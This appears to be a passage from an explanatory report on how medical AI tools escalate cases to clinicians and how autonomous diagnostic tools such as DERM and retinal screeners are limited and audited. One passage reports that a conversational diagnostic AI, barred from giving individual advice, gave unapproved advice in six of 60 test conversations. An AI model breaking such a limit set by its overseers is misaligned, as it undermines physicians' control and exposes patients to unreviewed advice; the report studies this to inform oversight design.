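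The simplest trigger for escalation is a positive result, because someone has to act on it anyway. But a pathway that refers only positive results won't catch the cases the tool missed. In the example of 10,000 children, clinicians would see the 2,600 with positive results, 800 of whom are healthy, but none of the 200 the tool missed.

A danger symptom should lead to escalation whatever the tool's result, since a normal result for glue ear doesn't rule out a more serious illness. The nurse therefore has to ask about these symptoms every time, preferably before anyone looks at the result.

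Software can now read cell samples and images of the cervix in cervical screening. Galani, Zikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Cervical Cancer Screening in the HPV-Vaccinated and Digital Era*, report that its reading typically differs from an expert's in fewer than 5% of cases. For pilot schemes, they recommend a clear escalation route, such as a compulsory second look by a human whenever the software and the expert disagree.

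That is a small addition, but it comes on top of an expert reading of every sample, because detecting a disagreement requires two readings. A low rate of disagreement also doesn't mean a low rate of error. In the lung-slide trial, pathologists were often wrong about the same slides as the AI, and a rule based on disagreement could miss those errors. The clinic also has to decide who reviews the disagreements, because an expert who rechecks their own reading after learning the software's answer may simply switch to it.

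*Explainability and Human Oversight for AI-Generated Exercise Guidance in Digital Healthcare* (Pan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that services define three levels of response before they launch a tool. The service would release some recommendations with standard safeguards, ask a professional to confirm others, and refer the remaining cases for further care. The proposal concerns exercise advice, such as a strength-training programme for an older person with high blood pressure. Nobody has tested it, and Pan and colleagues present it as a conceptual aid that still needs pilot and safety studies.

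The three levels would fit the glue-ear tool fairly well. A clinic could release an all-clear, with written advice about when to come back, if the measurement was good and the parent had no concerns. A clinician could confirm positive and doubtful results. Children with a danger symptom or delayed speech would go straight to a specialist, even if their result was normal. Pan and colleagues suggest human review for vulnerable users as well as for risky or ambiguous outputs. This matters because a rule based on the child's speech can catch a wrong all-clear that a rule based on the tool's output would miss.

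### When the tool declines to answer

A tool abstains when it gives no result because the input is poor or its confidence is too low. It compares its confidence in each result with a threshold that its makers or the clinic have chosen. At 85% confidence, the tool would give a result if the threshold were 80%, but would abstain and pass the case to a clinician if the threshold were 90%. A lower threshold sends fewer cases to clinicians but lets more errors go unnoticed.

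The example of 10,000 children shows the effect, again with invented numbers. Without abstention, the tool misses 200 of the 2,000 children with glue ear. Suppose that it abstains on 1,500 children, who include 120 of those 200. Clinicians examine all 1,500 and identify 80% of the 120, which is 96 children. They miss the other 24. The tool gives the remaining 80 a confident all-clear, and no clinician ever sees them. Altogether, 104 missed cases remain. (This split has nothing to do with the earlier one, in which the fluid cleared by itself in 120 of the 200.)

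Other thresholds might give results like these:

| Children passed to clinicians | Tool's misses among them | Found by clinicians | Missed by clinicians | Never seen | Missed cases in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 500 | 60 | 48 | 12 | 140 | 152 |
| 1,500 | 120 | 96 | 24 | 80 | 104 |
| 3,000 | 150 | 120 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

With each step down the table, clinicians must examine more children to find one extra case: about 10 in the first step, 21 in the second and 63 in the third. If each child takes 15 minutes, examining 1,500 children takes 375 hours. Examining another 1,500 takes another 375 hours but finds only 24 more cases, because most of the tool's errors are among its doubtful cases.

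The total of 104 also depends on the generous assumption that clinicians would identify every case of glue ear among the 1,500 children that the tool would have identified correctly if it had answered. If there were 200 such cases and clinicians missed 20% of them, the total would rise by 40 to 144. At the same miss rate, if there were 480 such cases, clinicians would miss as many of them as they caught among the cases the tool would have missed, so abstention would not reduce the total.

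Abstention works only if the tool is less confident when it is wrong. Brodeur and colleagues examined the intermediate reasoning of AMIE, a conversational system, and found that its confidence was not associated with its accuracy. Its confidence rose during a conversation whether or not it was heading for the right diagnosis. If the glue-ear tool's confidence were equally uninformative, the 1,500 children would include only about 30 of the 200 missed cases, as would any random group of that size. Clinicians would find 24 of them, leaving 176 missed. A clinic should therefore check that errors cluster among the doubtful results before it relies on a threshold.

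The central weakness of escalation is that a confident but wrong "no disease" result doesn't trigger it, even when the tool's confidence is informative. The measurement is usable, the confidence is high, the finding is negative and the software is running normally. The 80 children whom no clinician sees can be found only through something other than the tool's output, such as a danger symptom, a doctor who has looked in the ear, or a parent who isn't satisfied.

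### When a family starts the escalation

Under Martha's rule, families in English hospitals can already escalate a case without the treating doctors' agreement. The rule is named after Martha Mills, who was 13 when she injured her pancreas in a cycling accident in 2021 and developed sepsis at King's College Hospital in London. Her parents repeatedly warned staff that she was getting worse. She died, and a coroner ruled in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier, according to the BBC's *Martha's rule rolled out to all acute hospitals in England*.

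Under Martha's Rule, patients, families and staff can call for an urgent review if they think a patient is deteriorating and nobody is responding to their concerns. *Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), an article by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, says the reviewer should be a suitably skilled clinician from outside the treating team, who then explains the outcome to the person who called. Staff also have to ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. The rule doesn't entitle anyone to a particular test or treatment, and it is not a general second-opinion service.

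NHS England's *Over 10,000 calls to Martha’s Rule in first 16 months* (2026) reports that the first 10,119 calls led to changes in treatment for 1,885 patients, or nearly one patient for every five calls. It describes 446 of these changes as potentially life-saving. There was no comparison group, so some of these patients might have had the same treatment a little later without a call.

NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) and the law firm's article give later running totals. Subtracting each total from the next shows how the calls changed as the scheme spread:

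| Period | Calls | Calls about acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to December 2025 | 10,119 | 3,457 | 34% |
| January to March 2026 | 3,362 | 879 | 26% |
| April to July 2026 | 5,696 | 1,324 | 23% |

The share of calls that concerned a rapidly worsening patient fell by about a third, but the number of such calls rose from about 216 a month in the first period to 331 a month in the last. Late corrections to the data may account for some of the change. Still, this is roughly what one would expect as more people learn that they can call, with more of the calls being non-urgent while the scheme finds more patients in danger.

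Staff make fewer calls than patients and families, but their calls more often help to identify acute deterioration. NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) counts 1,781 staff calls up to February 2026, 61% of which did so. Subtracting these from the March totals gives about 28% for patients and families. Their calls are still worth taking seriously, because they accounted for roughly three-quarters of the deteriorating patients identified.

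In June 2026 the government announced the rule's extension to maternity care in the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026). Accident and emergency departments are due to follow by March 2028, according to LBC's *Martha’s Rule to be extended to every hospital A&E department in England*. A pilot in the emergency departments of seven hospital trusts received 69 calls in eight months, just over one per trust each month. Fears that families would overwhelm such a line therefore seem exaggerated, though calls might increase once more people know about it.

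None of this would help a child with glue ear at home, who is neither in hospital nor deteriorating quickly, but a clinic could copy the design. A parent who doubted an all-clear could ask for a clinician's judgement without having to persuade the nurse who ran the test. The request would go to someone who hadn't already accepted the result and who would explain their conclusion to the parent. The time limit could be weeks instead of hours.

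Patients seem to expect some kind of escalation pathway. Zhou, Hoda and Ling (2026), in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health*, surveyed 275 people in Australia, and 86.9% agreed that they expected to be told how to raise concerns about the use of AI tools. Three people (1.1%) disagreed. The researchers interpret this as a demand for clear ways to have an AI's output explained, corrected or escalated. Although the survey asked people to compare consultation summaries, not diagnoses, and 71% of respondents had a university degree, agreement this widespread is hard to dismiss.

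Letting families request a clinician's review can't catch every missed case. Parents will ask only if they still suspect a problem, and a confident all-clear makes them less likely to. Some will also hesitate to challenge a clinic, particularly if they don't speak the language well.

### A physician who watches every conversation

The AMIE study by Brodeur and colleagues used a much more expensive safeguard. AMIE is a conversational system from Google that asks about symptoms and suggests diagnoses. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent appointments at a primary care clinic in Boston typed answers to its questions up to five days before they saw a clinician. At the end, AMIE gave them a list of possible diagnoses to discuss at the appointment, so patients saw its suggestions before their own clinician had judged them.

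One of seven physicians watched each conversation live, on a video call in which the patient shared their screen. The physician stayed out of sight and had instructions to interrupt if there was an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or somebody else, if the conversation caused significant distress, if the physician saw a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

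The physicians stopped none of the 100 conversations, but they spoke to the patient in three of them. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's statement that a past operation was still to come. The first two remarks addressed the kind of risk that escalation pathways exist for, but the headline figure of zero stops does not include them.

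That figure also leaves room for a fair amount of risk. If three in every 100 conversations needed stopping, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing 100 in a row without a stop. The patients were also relatively safe to begin with, because clinic staff had ruled out emergencies and the researchers had excluded pregnant patients and those with mental health complaints. The screening missed two people whose conversations with AMIE revealed excluded concerns that didn't match the reason recorded for their appointment. Nobody in the study needed emergency care, so Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to direct such patients remains unstudied in real life. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded the study.

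The handover to the treating clinician worked less well than the supervision. The physician who watched a conversation never treated that patient, so the treating clinician relied on a transcript and summary that research staff sent by email. In 16 of 60 surveys about their appointments (27%), clinicians reported that they hadn't had a chance to read either document. Brodeur and colleagues blame the time it took to store and send the files, since AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records. They expect a connected system to do better.

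These failures did little harm because the patients had appointments anyway. Two of the 100 missed theirs, one because she was outside the state and the other because the symptoms had gone, but both later saw a doctor and came to no harm. AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in only 55 of 98 cases, and its full list left out the final diagnosis in ten. Those ten patients still reached a clinician without needing a trigger to escalate their cases. Sending every patient to a clinician avoids the problem of the confident all-clear, but it saves the least clinical time.

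### A physician who decides later

Live supervision occupies a physician for the whole conversation. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of AMIE designed to avoid this. It takes the patient's history but must not give a diagnosis or any other individual advice. A second AI program checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it and can rewrite the reply up to three times.

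After the conversation, the system drafts a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, along with a message to the patient. A physician later reads both alongside the full transcript, can edit them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The patient receives no diagnosis before this review, so every case goes to a physician by default.

The researchers tested the design with actors who played patients in 60 scenarios. Early-career doctors and a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants also took histories under the same ban on advice. The AI withheld individual advice in 90% of its 60 conversations, but in the other six it gave advice that no physician had approved. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants withheld advice in 92% of conversations, and the doctors in 72%. The AI asked about only 64% of the danger symptoms that examiners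 considered important, which should trigger urgent action, though the two human groups asked about fewer, at 40% and 52%.

The physicians approved the AI's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases and asked for a follow-up consultation in the other four. The leading diagnosis was right in only 49 cases, according to an automated rating, so the physicians probably approved at least seven messages based on a wrong diagnosis. Their edits did not improve the quality of the diagnosis in 93% of cases and reduced it in 22%. Independent physicians rated the overseeing physician's decision as appropriate in only half of the cases, and mostly criticized how the physician had edited the notes. Getting a case to a physician is not enough to ensure that mistakes are caught, as the experiments on automation bias also showed.

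The physicians often added advice to both the AI's drafts and the human ones about when a patient needed more urgent or specialist care. In one example from Vedadi and colleagues, the AI's note didn't mention that the patient might need to go into hospital.

Overseeing a case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. But the patient has to wait for the physician's decision, and that delay could be dangerous. Vedadi and colleagues count referrals and other interventions as individual advice, so a strict ban on the AI giving such advice could stop it from telling a patient with chest pain to go to hospital now. A clinic that adopted the design would need an exception for emergencies and a time limit for the physician's decision. The study couldn't test either safeguard because its patients were actors, who were never in danger while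 they waited.

### Where pathways break down

A referral helps only if the child attends. Suppose that one in ten of the 1,500 children on whom the tool abstains never sees the clinician. If the same proportion applies to the 120 children the tool missed, 12 of them don't arrive. Clinicians identify 80% of the other 108, about 86 children, and the total number of missed cases rises from 104 to about 114. The total could be higher if the families who miss appointments are also those whose children most need help. Text-message reminders are a cheap first step, and Galani and colleagues report that they have reduced missed appointments and improved follow-up in cervical screening.

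Queues can also make a pathway fail, though more gradually. If a tool sends an audiology clinic 75 children a week and the clinic can see 60, the queue grows by 15 a week. After six months, 390 children are waiting, and a new referral waits six and a half weeks. Ear fluid comes and goes, so a child who has waited that long may need a fresh test, which adds to the work. The clinic will be tempted to lower the tool's confidence threshold so that fewer children join the queue. This would increase missed cases, which managers might overlook if they see the change as a scheduling decision. In the earlier table, cutting the number of children passed to clinicians from 1,500 to 500 raises the missed cases from 104 to 152.

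Too many alerts can have a similar effect even without a queue. Of the 1,500 children in the example, only about one in 12 is a case the tool would have missed. A clinician who finds nothing wrong in most of them may start to hurry. Galani and colleagues list over-referral by oversensitive AI among the problems in cervical screening. Clinics can reduce this risk by keeping urgent alerts, such as those for danger symptoms, separate from routine ones, such as those for failed measurements, so that a child with a spreading infection doesn't wait behind less urgent cases.

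In many places there is no clinician to receive the case. Some of the families in rural Iran lived hours from a specialist. Galani and colleagues report that fewer than 20% of women in low- and middle-income countries have routine cervical screening, which they attribute to a shortage of trained staff, poor infrastructure and low awareness. They also report that nurses in such areas have maintained the quality of screening by sending images to experts elsewhere. For services with few specialists, Pan and colleagues suggest a minimum set of safeguards that includes plain-language warnings, cautious default advice and an escalation route that people can reach. A glue-ear clinic with no audiologist nearby might, by default, repeat every doubtful test after three months and send the measurements to a distant specialist if the second result is still unclear.

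## Safeguards for tools that act without a clinician's review

An escalation pathway lets a tool's confident all-clears through, as intended when the tool is autonomous. Nobody rechecks most of the patients it clears, so their safety depends on limits that the makers and the health service set beforehand and on checks that the service makes afterwards. The limits cover what the tool may look for, whom it may test, which images it must reject and how readily it raises an alarm. For the checks, the service re-reads a sample of cleared cases and watches for a decline in the tool's performance.

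### Limits set in advance

AEYE-DS, an American tool that examines photographs of the retina, is permitted only for a narrow use. According to Glance's *FDA clears first-ever fully autonomous AI portable DR screening* (2024), it detects only diabetic retinopathy (damage to the retina caused by diabetes) that is more than mild. Patients must have diabetes, be at least 22 and never have been diagnosed with retinopathy. This narrow use makes the tool easier to test, because researchers can compare every answer with a specialist's. But a patient who gets the all-clear may believe that their eyes are fine, even though the result doesn't rule out other diseases such as glaucoma.

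DERM is a British tool that assesses photographs of skin lesions for cancer. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) lists it as unsuitable for patients under 18, for anyone with four or more lesions, and for lesions that are ulcerated, wider than 2.3 cm, hidden by hair or a tattoo, or on the genitals, palms or soles. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent cancer pathway fall outside DERM's limits, according to the *Committee discussion* from NICE, which advises the NHS on new treatments and devices. Those patients still need a clinician. People from Black and Asian ethnic groups are more likely to have lesions on the palms and soles, so they are more likely to miss out on the faster service.

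A tool should also reject images it can't read. In Earnshaw and colleagues' study, at a hospital in north-west England, 208 of 1,230 lesions (17%) went to a dermatologist because the image was unsuitable for the software. This safeguard doesn't always work. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* describes software in India that accepted the photographs of 682 of 686 eyes, although human graders rejected 50. Of those 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts, which cloud the view of the retina, and the software rejected none of the 21. It detected only 78.9% of the disease that needed referral, though poor images may explain only part of the shortfall.

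The threshold for an alarm depends on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. If a miss is k times as bad, and the tool gives a lesion a probability p of being cancer, raising the alarm is better when p × k is greater than 1 − p, or equivalently when p is greater than 1 ÷ (k + 1). If a missed melanoma is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary appointment, the threshold is 5%. Earnshaw and colleagues give a similar example, in which DERM might label a lesion as melanoma even though it has a 95% chance of being a harmless mole. Hospitals can adjust the threshold. For glue ear, where a miss might be only four times as bad as a false alarm, it would be 20%. The rule works only if the tool's probabilities are accurate.

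### How many cleared cases to re-read

To find out whether the limits on a tool work, someone has to re-examine patients it has cleared. Let r be the share of cleared cases that are missed diagnoses. If the service re-reads n cleared cases chosen at random, the chance of finding no misses is (1 − r)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the service has to re-read about 3 ÷ r cases.

| Misses among cleared cases | Cases to re-read if the re-reader spots every miss | Cases to re-read if the re-reader spots half |
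|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99 | 199 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

If its re-reader is very good, a service that re-reads 299 cases and finds no misses can therefore be fairly confident that the miss rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. The right-hand column matters because, as the experiments on clinician review showed, people often fail to spot a tool's errors. A re-reader who knows that the tool cleared every case on the list may also be less careful, so the service should mix in some cases that the tool flagged.

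Detecting a rise in the share of all-clears that are wrong takes a larger sample than finding a single miss. In the earlier example of 10,000 children, 200 of the 7,400 all-clears were wrong, or 2.7%. If the tool's sensitivity fell from 90% to 80%, that rate would rise to 5.3%. The clinic would need to retest about 320 cleared children to have an 80% chance of noticing the rise, if it accepts a 5% risk of a false alert. With a rarer disease, a service would have to re-read about 1,600 cases to notice a rise from 0.5% to 1%.

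An audit measures how well the tool performs but does little for individual patients. Retesting 300 of the 7,400 cleared children would find about eight of the 200 missed cases. The other 192 would benefit only if the clinic responded by recalling everyone or changing the threshold.

A tool's performance can decline for several reasons. Hickman, Baxter and Gilbert (2021), in *Adoption of artificial intelligence in breast imaging*, warn that software which keeps learning from new cases can drift and become biased, and they call for regular audits. DERM avoids this problem because its algorithm is fixed, as NICE's *The technologies* explains. A fixed algorithm can still perform worse if a clinic buys a different camera or starts to receive different patients. Makers also release new versions, and evidence about an old version is only a rough guide to the new one. Thomas, Hyde and colleagues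 (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, followed 14,500 DERM cases at two NHS hospitals. In a commentary of the same title, Anderson, Lo and Guitera (2024) point out that the algorithm changed partway through.

The figures a clinic can watch daily, such as the share of patients cleared or images rejected, would reveal a broken camera but probably not a moderate loss of sensitivity. Suppose 60 of every 1,000 lesions are cancers and the tool's sensitivity drops from 95% to 85%. It would miss nine cancers instead of three, but the number of patients cleared would rise by only six in a thousand. One inexpensive test is to run a few hundred stored images of confirmed cancers through the software after every update, though this can't reveal a problem with a new camera.

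### Eye photographs

IDx-DR, the retinal screening tool now sold as LumineticsCore, has the longest record of autonomous diagnosis in the United States. Staff take the photographs during an ordinary appointment. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% in the 900-patient trial that led to the tool's authorisation in 2018, so the tool missed about 13 of every 100 people with the disease. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* adds that it could grade 96.1% of patients' images. The maker reports that over 1,000 clinics use it.

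Other tools have followed LumineticsCore. FDA's public database, *Total Product Life Cycle*, lists clearances for its maker, Digital Diagnostics, and for AEYE Health and Eyenuk. The database defines these tools as prescription devices, so patients can't buy one on their own. *FDA clears AI device for portable diabetic retinopathy screening*, in Retinal Physician, reports company figures for AEYE-DS of 92 to 93% sensitivity and 89 to 94% specificity.

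The best evidence about children comes from a randomised trial in an American diabetes clinic, reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024). The trial enrolled 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes. Eighty-one had their eyes photographed and assessed by the software at the clinic. The other 83 were referred to an eye specialist and told why the examination mattered. All 81 in the first group completed an eye examination, compared with 22% of the second group within six months.

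The software reported disease in 25 of the 81. Sixteen of the 25 (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with 22% in the other group, but the two groups had very different reasons to go. The 25 had just heard that the software had found disease, while the other group had only heard that they were due for a check.

A retina specialist who reviewed the photographs judged that the software had missed nobody but had a specificity of 78.9%, which implies that about ten of the 81 had the disease and about 15 of the 25 were false alarms. A false alarm here sends a family to a specialist, a visit that guidelines recommend anyway. Ten cases are too few to show that the tool rarely misses disease in children, and an earlier study by the same group found a sensitivity of 85.7%.

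Patients' survey answers also suggest that some didn't understand their result. Of the 80 who responded in the software group, 66 agreed that their eyes were healthy. The software had reported disease in 25 of the group's 81 patients, so at least ten people agreed despite an abnormal result. Some of those results may have been false alarms, but the patients couldn't have known that from the software.

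Wolf and colleagues used LumineticsCore's technology in people aged 21 or under, for whom the FDA had not cleared it. The paper lists Digital Diagnostics among its affiliations. The trial measured attendance and didn't follow patients long enough to show whether any of them kept more of their sight.

Scotland added software to an existing national screening programme for diabetic eye disease. *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme* (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015) describes a network of cameras that started in 2003, with software that helps to grade the photographs and can generate appointments and referrals to hospital eye clinics. Grading software that grew out of work at the University of Aberdeen had a large early test in London. In *Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography*, Goatman, Charnley and colleagues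 (2011) ran it on 8,271 consecutive screening episodes that people had already graded, and arbitrators settled the disagreements. In that test, 346 episodes (4.2%) were classed as unassessable. It is unclear how much of the grading in Scotland is now done by the software without a person.

National screening programmes add other checks to the reading of each photograph. *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, a 2026 review of European schemes, describes test sets for graders, external inspections, and procedures to make sure that nobody drops out of follow-up. England publishes its rates of attendance, technical failure and referral every quarter. Regular screening also gives another chance to detect a missed case, which matters because diabetic eye disease causes no symptoms until it is advanced. Repeat screening helps less if the software misses the same faint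 signs each time.

### Skin cancer in the NHS

DERM has the most detailed public record in Britain. A nurse, healthcare assistant or medical photographer takes a magnified picture of the lesion with a smartphone and a special lens. If the software labels the lesion as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient from the urgent pathway with advice to watch for changes. An NHS dermatologist reviews everyone else. The advice is a more useful safeguard for skin lesions than for eye disease or glue ear, because most people can see whether a mole is changing.

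NICE compared two studies of DERM working alone with dermatologists who judged the same kind of lesion:

| Comparison | Cancers found: DERM | Cancers found: dermatologists | Non-cancers cleared: DERM | Non-cancers cleared: dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists using photographs | 94.0% | 97.0% | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Dermatologists seeing patients | 96.0% | 93.8% | 45.0% | 77.4% |

The committee found no evidence that DERM missed more cancers than dermatologists, but neither study was designed to show that DERM and dermatologists were equally good. Black patients made up 0% of one study and 1% of the other. In the second study, DERM cleared far fewer harmless lesions than the dermatologists, as one would expect from a cautious threshold.

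NICE's committee at first recommended only more research. A review panel then decided that the committee hadn't properly followed the framework for early assessments. NICE's final *Recommendations* allow NHS services to use DERM for adults for three years while they collect more evidence. Services must have a clinician review the results of people with black or brown skin and must monitor accuracy regularly. NICE last reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left the recommendations unchanged.

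NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients should give informed consent, and that a hospital new to DERM should consider having clinicians check the tool's results until staff are confident in how they are using it. These checks let the hospital measure how many cancers the tool would have missed among its own patients.

Dermatologists at Earnshaw and colleagues' hospital were still checking the software's diagnoses, so the hospital's figures work as an audit. They reviewed images of 311 lesions for which the software had suggested a diagnosis and found four cancers that it had labelled as benign. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread, and the fourth was a squamous cell carcinoma, which can. The four cancers amount to 1.3% of the lesions, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 3.3%. The dermatologists may also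 have missed other cancers, because they discharged 231 of the 311 without a biopsy. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that it may be too early to remove the human check.

*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports figures from Skin Analytics, DERM's maker, that look better: 99.5% accuracy in ruling out cancer and about 98% sensitivity. If the first figure means that 0.5% of cleared lesions are cancers, a hospital that checked 311 cleared lesions would expect one or two misses, and would find four or more by chance about 7% of the time. The hospital's result is a reason for more auditing, but it doesn't disprove the company's claim.

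A figure like 99.5% also sounds more reassuring than it should. NICE reports that about 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, and NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases. Out of 1,000 lesions, about 60 would be cancers and 300 would be cleared. At 98% sensitivity, the tool would miss about one cancer, and 99.6% of its all-clears would be right. At 95% sensitivity, it would miss three, and 99% of its all-clears would still be right.

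Clinician review would catch some of those three cancers, but it would also send more people to a dermatologist. NICE cites an estimate that review could raise sensitivity from 95% to about 98%, which would find roughly two more of the 60 cancers. In Thomas and colleagues' study, reviewers overturned 40 to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed. Applied to 300 discharges, that would send another 120 to 150 people to a dermatologist, or about 65 to 85 for each extra cancer found. These figures come from different studies, so the result is only a rough guide. Many patients would probably still want the review, but a hospital with no free appointments might not be able to offer it.

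Results from hospitals that have dropped the clinician's check are only starting to appear. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) summarises a conference presentation by Lucy Thomas and colleagues on 8,391 patients at two hospital sites. At these sites, 86% of patients agreed to let the software decide. After exclusions, the software discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other. The researchers estimate this saved 2,851 hours of clinicians' time compared with seeing everyone in person. They describe missed cancers as rare and found no harm "within available follow-up". The summary omits the number of missed cancers and the length of follow-up. A skincare brand partly funded the study.

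The NHS is expanding its use of DERM anyway. Stanciuc reports that from autumn 2026 all 18 hospital trusts in the South East of England will use the tool to discharge patients without a dermatologist, in a three-year programme covering another nine million people. Twenty-five English trusts already use it in some form.

### Mammograms and chest X-rays

In breast screening, most images are normal and cancer is rare, so letting software clear images automatically is attractive but hard to audit. Two radiologists read each of the 2.2 million mammograms taken in the UK every year. Hickman and colleagues cite estimates that software could identify 47 to 60% of mammograms as normal, so that only one radiologist, or none, would need to read them. By these estimates, the software would miss up to 7% of cancers. The estimates date from 2021 or earlier, when there were hardly any prospective studies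 of AI in radiology, so they are much weaker evidence than the results for eyes and skin.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of every 10,000 women screened have cancer. Software that missed 7% of these cancers would wrongly clear about six women among the 4,700 to 6,000 it cleared, or roughly one in 1,000. A radiologist would then have to re-read about 3,000 cleared mammograms to be 95% sure of finding at least one missed cancer. A screening programme can instead count the cancers that appear between screenings and look back at the earlier images. This costs less, but the results may take years.

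Some tuberculosis screening services already use software to read chest X-rays where there is no radiologist. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) discusses CAD4TB, which scores chest X-rays for signs of the disease. In an early study in Tanzania, it had an "area under the curve" of 0.84, which means that it would score a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis higher than a randomly chosen person without it 84% of the time. The number of missed cases depends on where a programme sets the cut-off score, and a person whose tuberculosis is missed can infect others.

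### When the alternative is a late diagnosis or none

The strongest argument for autonomous tools is that many patients get no test at all. Wolf and colleagues report that only 35 to 72% of young Americans with diabetes have the eye examinations that guidelines recommend. Their trial allows a rough comparison. If 100 young people with diabetic eye disease were referred to a specialist who never missed it, and 22% kept the appointment, the specialist would find 22 cases. If software with a sensitivity of 85.7% tested all 100 at the diabetes clinic, it would flag about 86. If 64% of those went on to a specialist, 55 would receive care, so the software would help more than twice as many people despite being less accurate.

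But those extra patients benefit because the test is immediate, and an immediate test doesn't have to be autonomous. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Rwandan trial in which software flagged 275 people with possible diabetic eye disease. Researchers randomly assigned them to hear the result straight away or to wait until a person had graded their images. Among those told straight away, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of those who waited. A clinic with enough staff could give the software's answer on the spot and have someone re-read the images that week.

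Autonomy is easiest to justify where no clinician is available to re-read the AI's results. Britain has dermatologists who could do this, but not enough of them. NICE cites a 2021 report of 659 consultant dermatologists in England and 159 unfilled posts, and NHS England says that 120,000 people waited more than 28 days in 2023/24 to learn whether they had skin cancer. Skin Analytics estimates that its AI tool, DERM, will free 13,500 consultant hours a year in the South East.

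The British case is also less straightforward because the patients who carry the risk don't get most of the benefit. A patient whom DERM clears would otherwise have seen a dermatologist eventually. They get a quicker answer but accept a small chance of a missed cancer, while the freed appointment goes to someone else. The appointment may not even be freed, because DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion and two that can precede cancer, so some people it clears will still need a diagnosis. NICE's committee worried that these people would move from the urgent queue to the routine one. Its lay members expected some patients to distrust the result and go back to their GP.

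### Patients who don't know that software is deciding

Brown and Yamoah argue that greater access can come with less accountability. They look at autonomous tools used for tuberculosis in Tanzania, eye and chest screening in Zambia, and chatbots in Ghana that ask about symptoms and recommend whether to seek care. They contend that in all three countries, patients may receive a result without learning that software produced it, how often the software is wrong, or how to ask for a person to review it. They also argue that greater accuracy wouldn't solve this.

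Brown and Yamoah propose three minimum requirements. Patients should be told, in their own language, that software is making the decision. Every tool should let a patient or clinician ask for human review before the result takes effect. And patients should receive an explanation they can understand. Few African countries have enforceable rules on AI, so Brown and Yamoah suggest that hospitals write these requirements into their contracts with suppliers.

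Their argument is stronger than their evidence that the problem exists. They didn't interview patients or inspect clinics, and they present the three requirements as hypotheses to test. Their evidence for Zambia is partly that published studies don't discuss what patients were told, but health workers there may have explained the software without anyone recording it.

The paper also leaves unclear how strong the human override should be. In some places it calls for review at a patient's request, and in others it treats the lack of mandatory review as the problem. Reviewing every case would remove the reason for using the tool where there are no radiologists. Review on request is more realistic, because a distant specialist could handle a few cases a week. But patients won't request a review unless they are told that software made the decision.

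At Thomas and colleagues' two NHS sites, most patients agreed to let DERM decide once they had the choice, even though surveys find little support for AI that acts alone. This suggests that disclosure needn't undermine an autonomous service. However, patients who declined could still see a dermatologist, and patients at a clinic without any specialist would have much less of a choice.

### Whether the results carry over to other tools

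The eye tools and DERM each answer a narrow question about one kind of image, which staff take in a standard way. The patients already belong to a known group, such as people with diabetes or people whose GP suspects skin cancer. The software can reject an image, and a person follows up any positive result. A clinic also keeps a list of everyone the tool has cleared, and nobody could audit the tool without that list.

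These tools are also mainly for adults. AEYE-DS is for people aged 22 and over, NICE's guidance on DERM covers only adults, and the trial in young people used software that the FDA had not cleared for their age group. Parents therefore can't assume that an autonomous tool with a good record is suitable for their child.

Like these tools, the glue-ear tool addresses one question and relies on a trained person to take the measurement. But before letting it clear children by itself, a clinic would need results from unselected children in primary care, which nobody has published. The clinic could then start by having a clinician check every all-clear, as NHS England advises for DERM. It would probably also exclude children with delayed speech, for whom a missed case would matter most.

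A small change in how people use a tool can weaken the evidence for it. In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced a version of DERM that pharmacies could use and that works from an ordinary smartphone photograph, without the special lens. It has European certification for autonomous use. But the NHS results come from magnified images that trained staff took of patients whose GPs already suspected cancer. In a pharmacy, the images would be different and far fewer customers would have cancer, so the new version needs its own audit.

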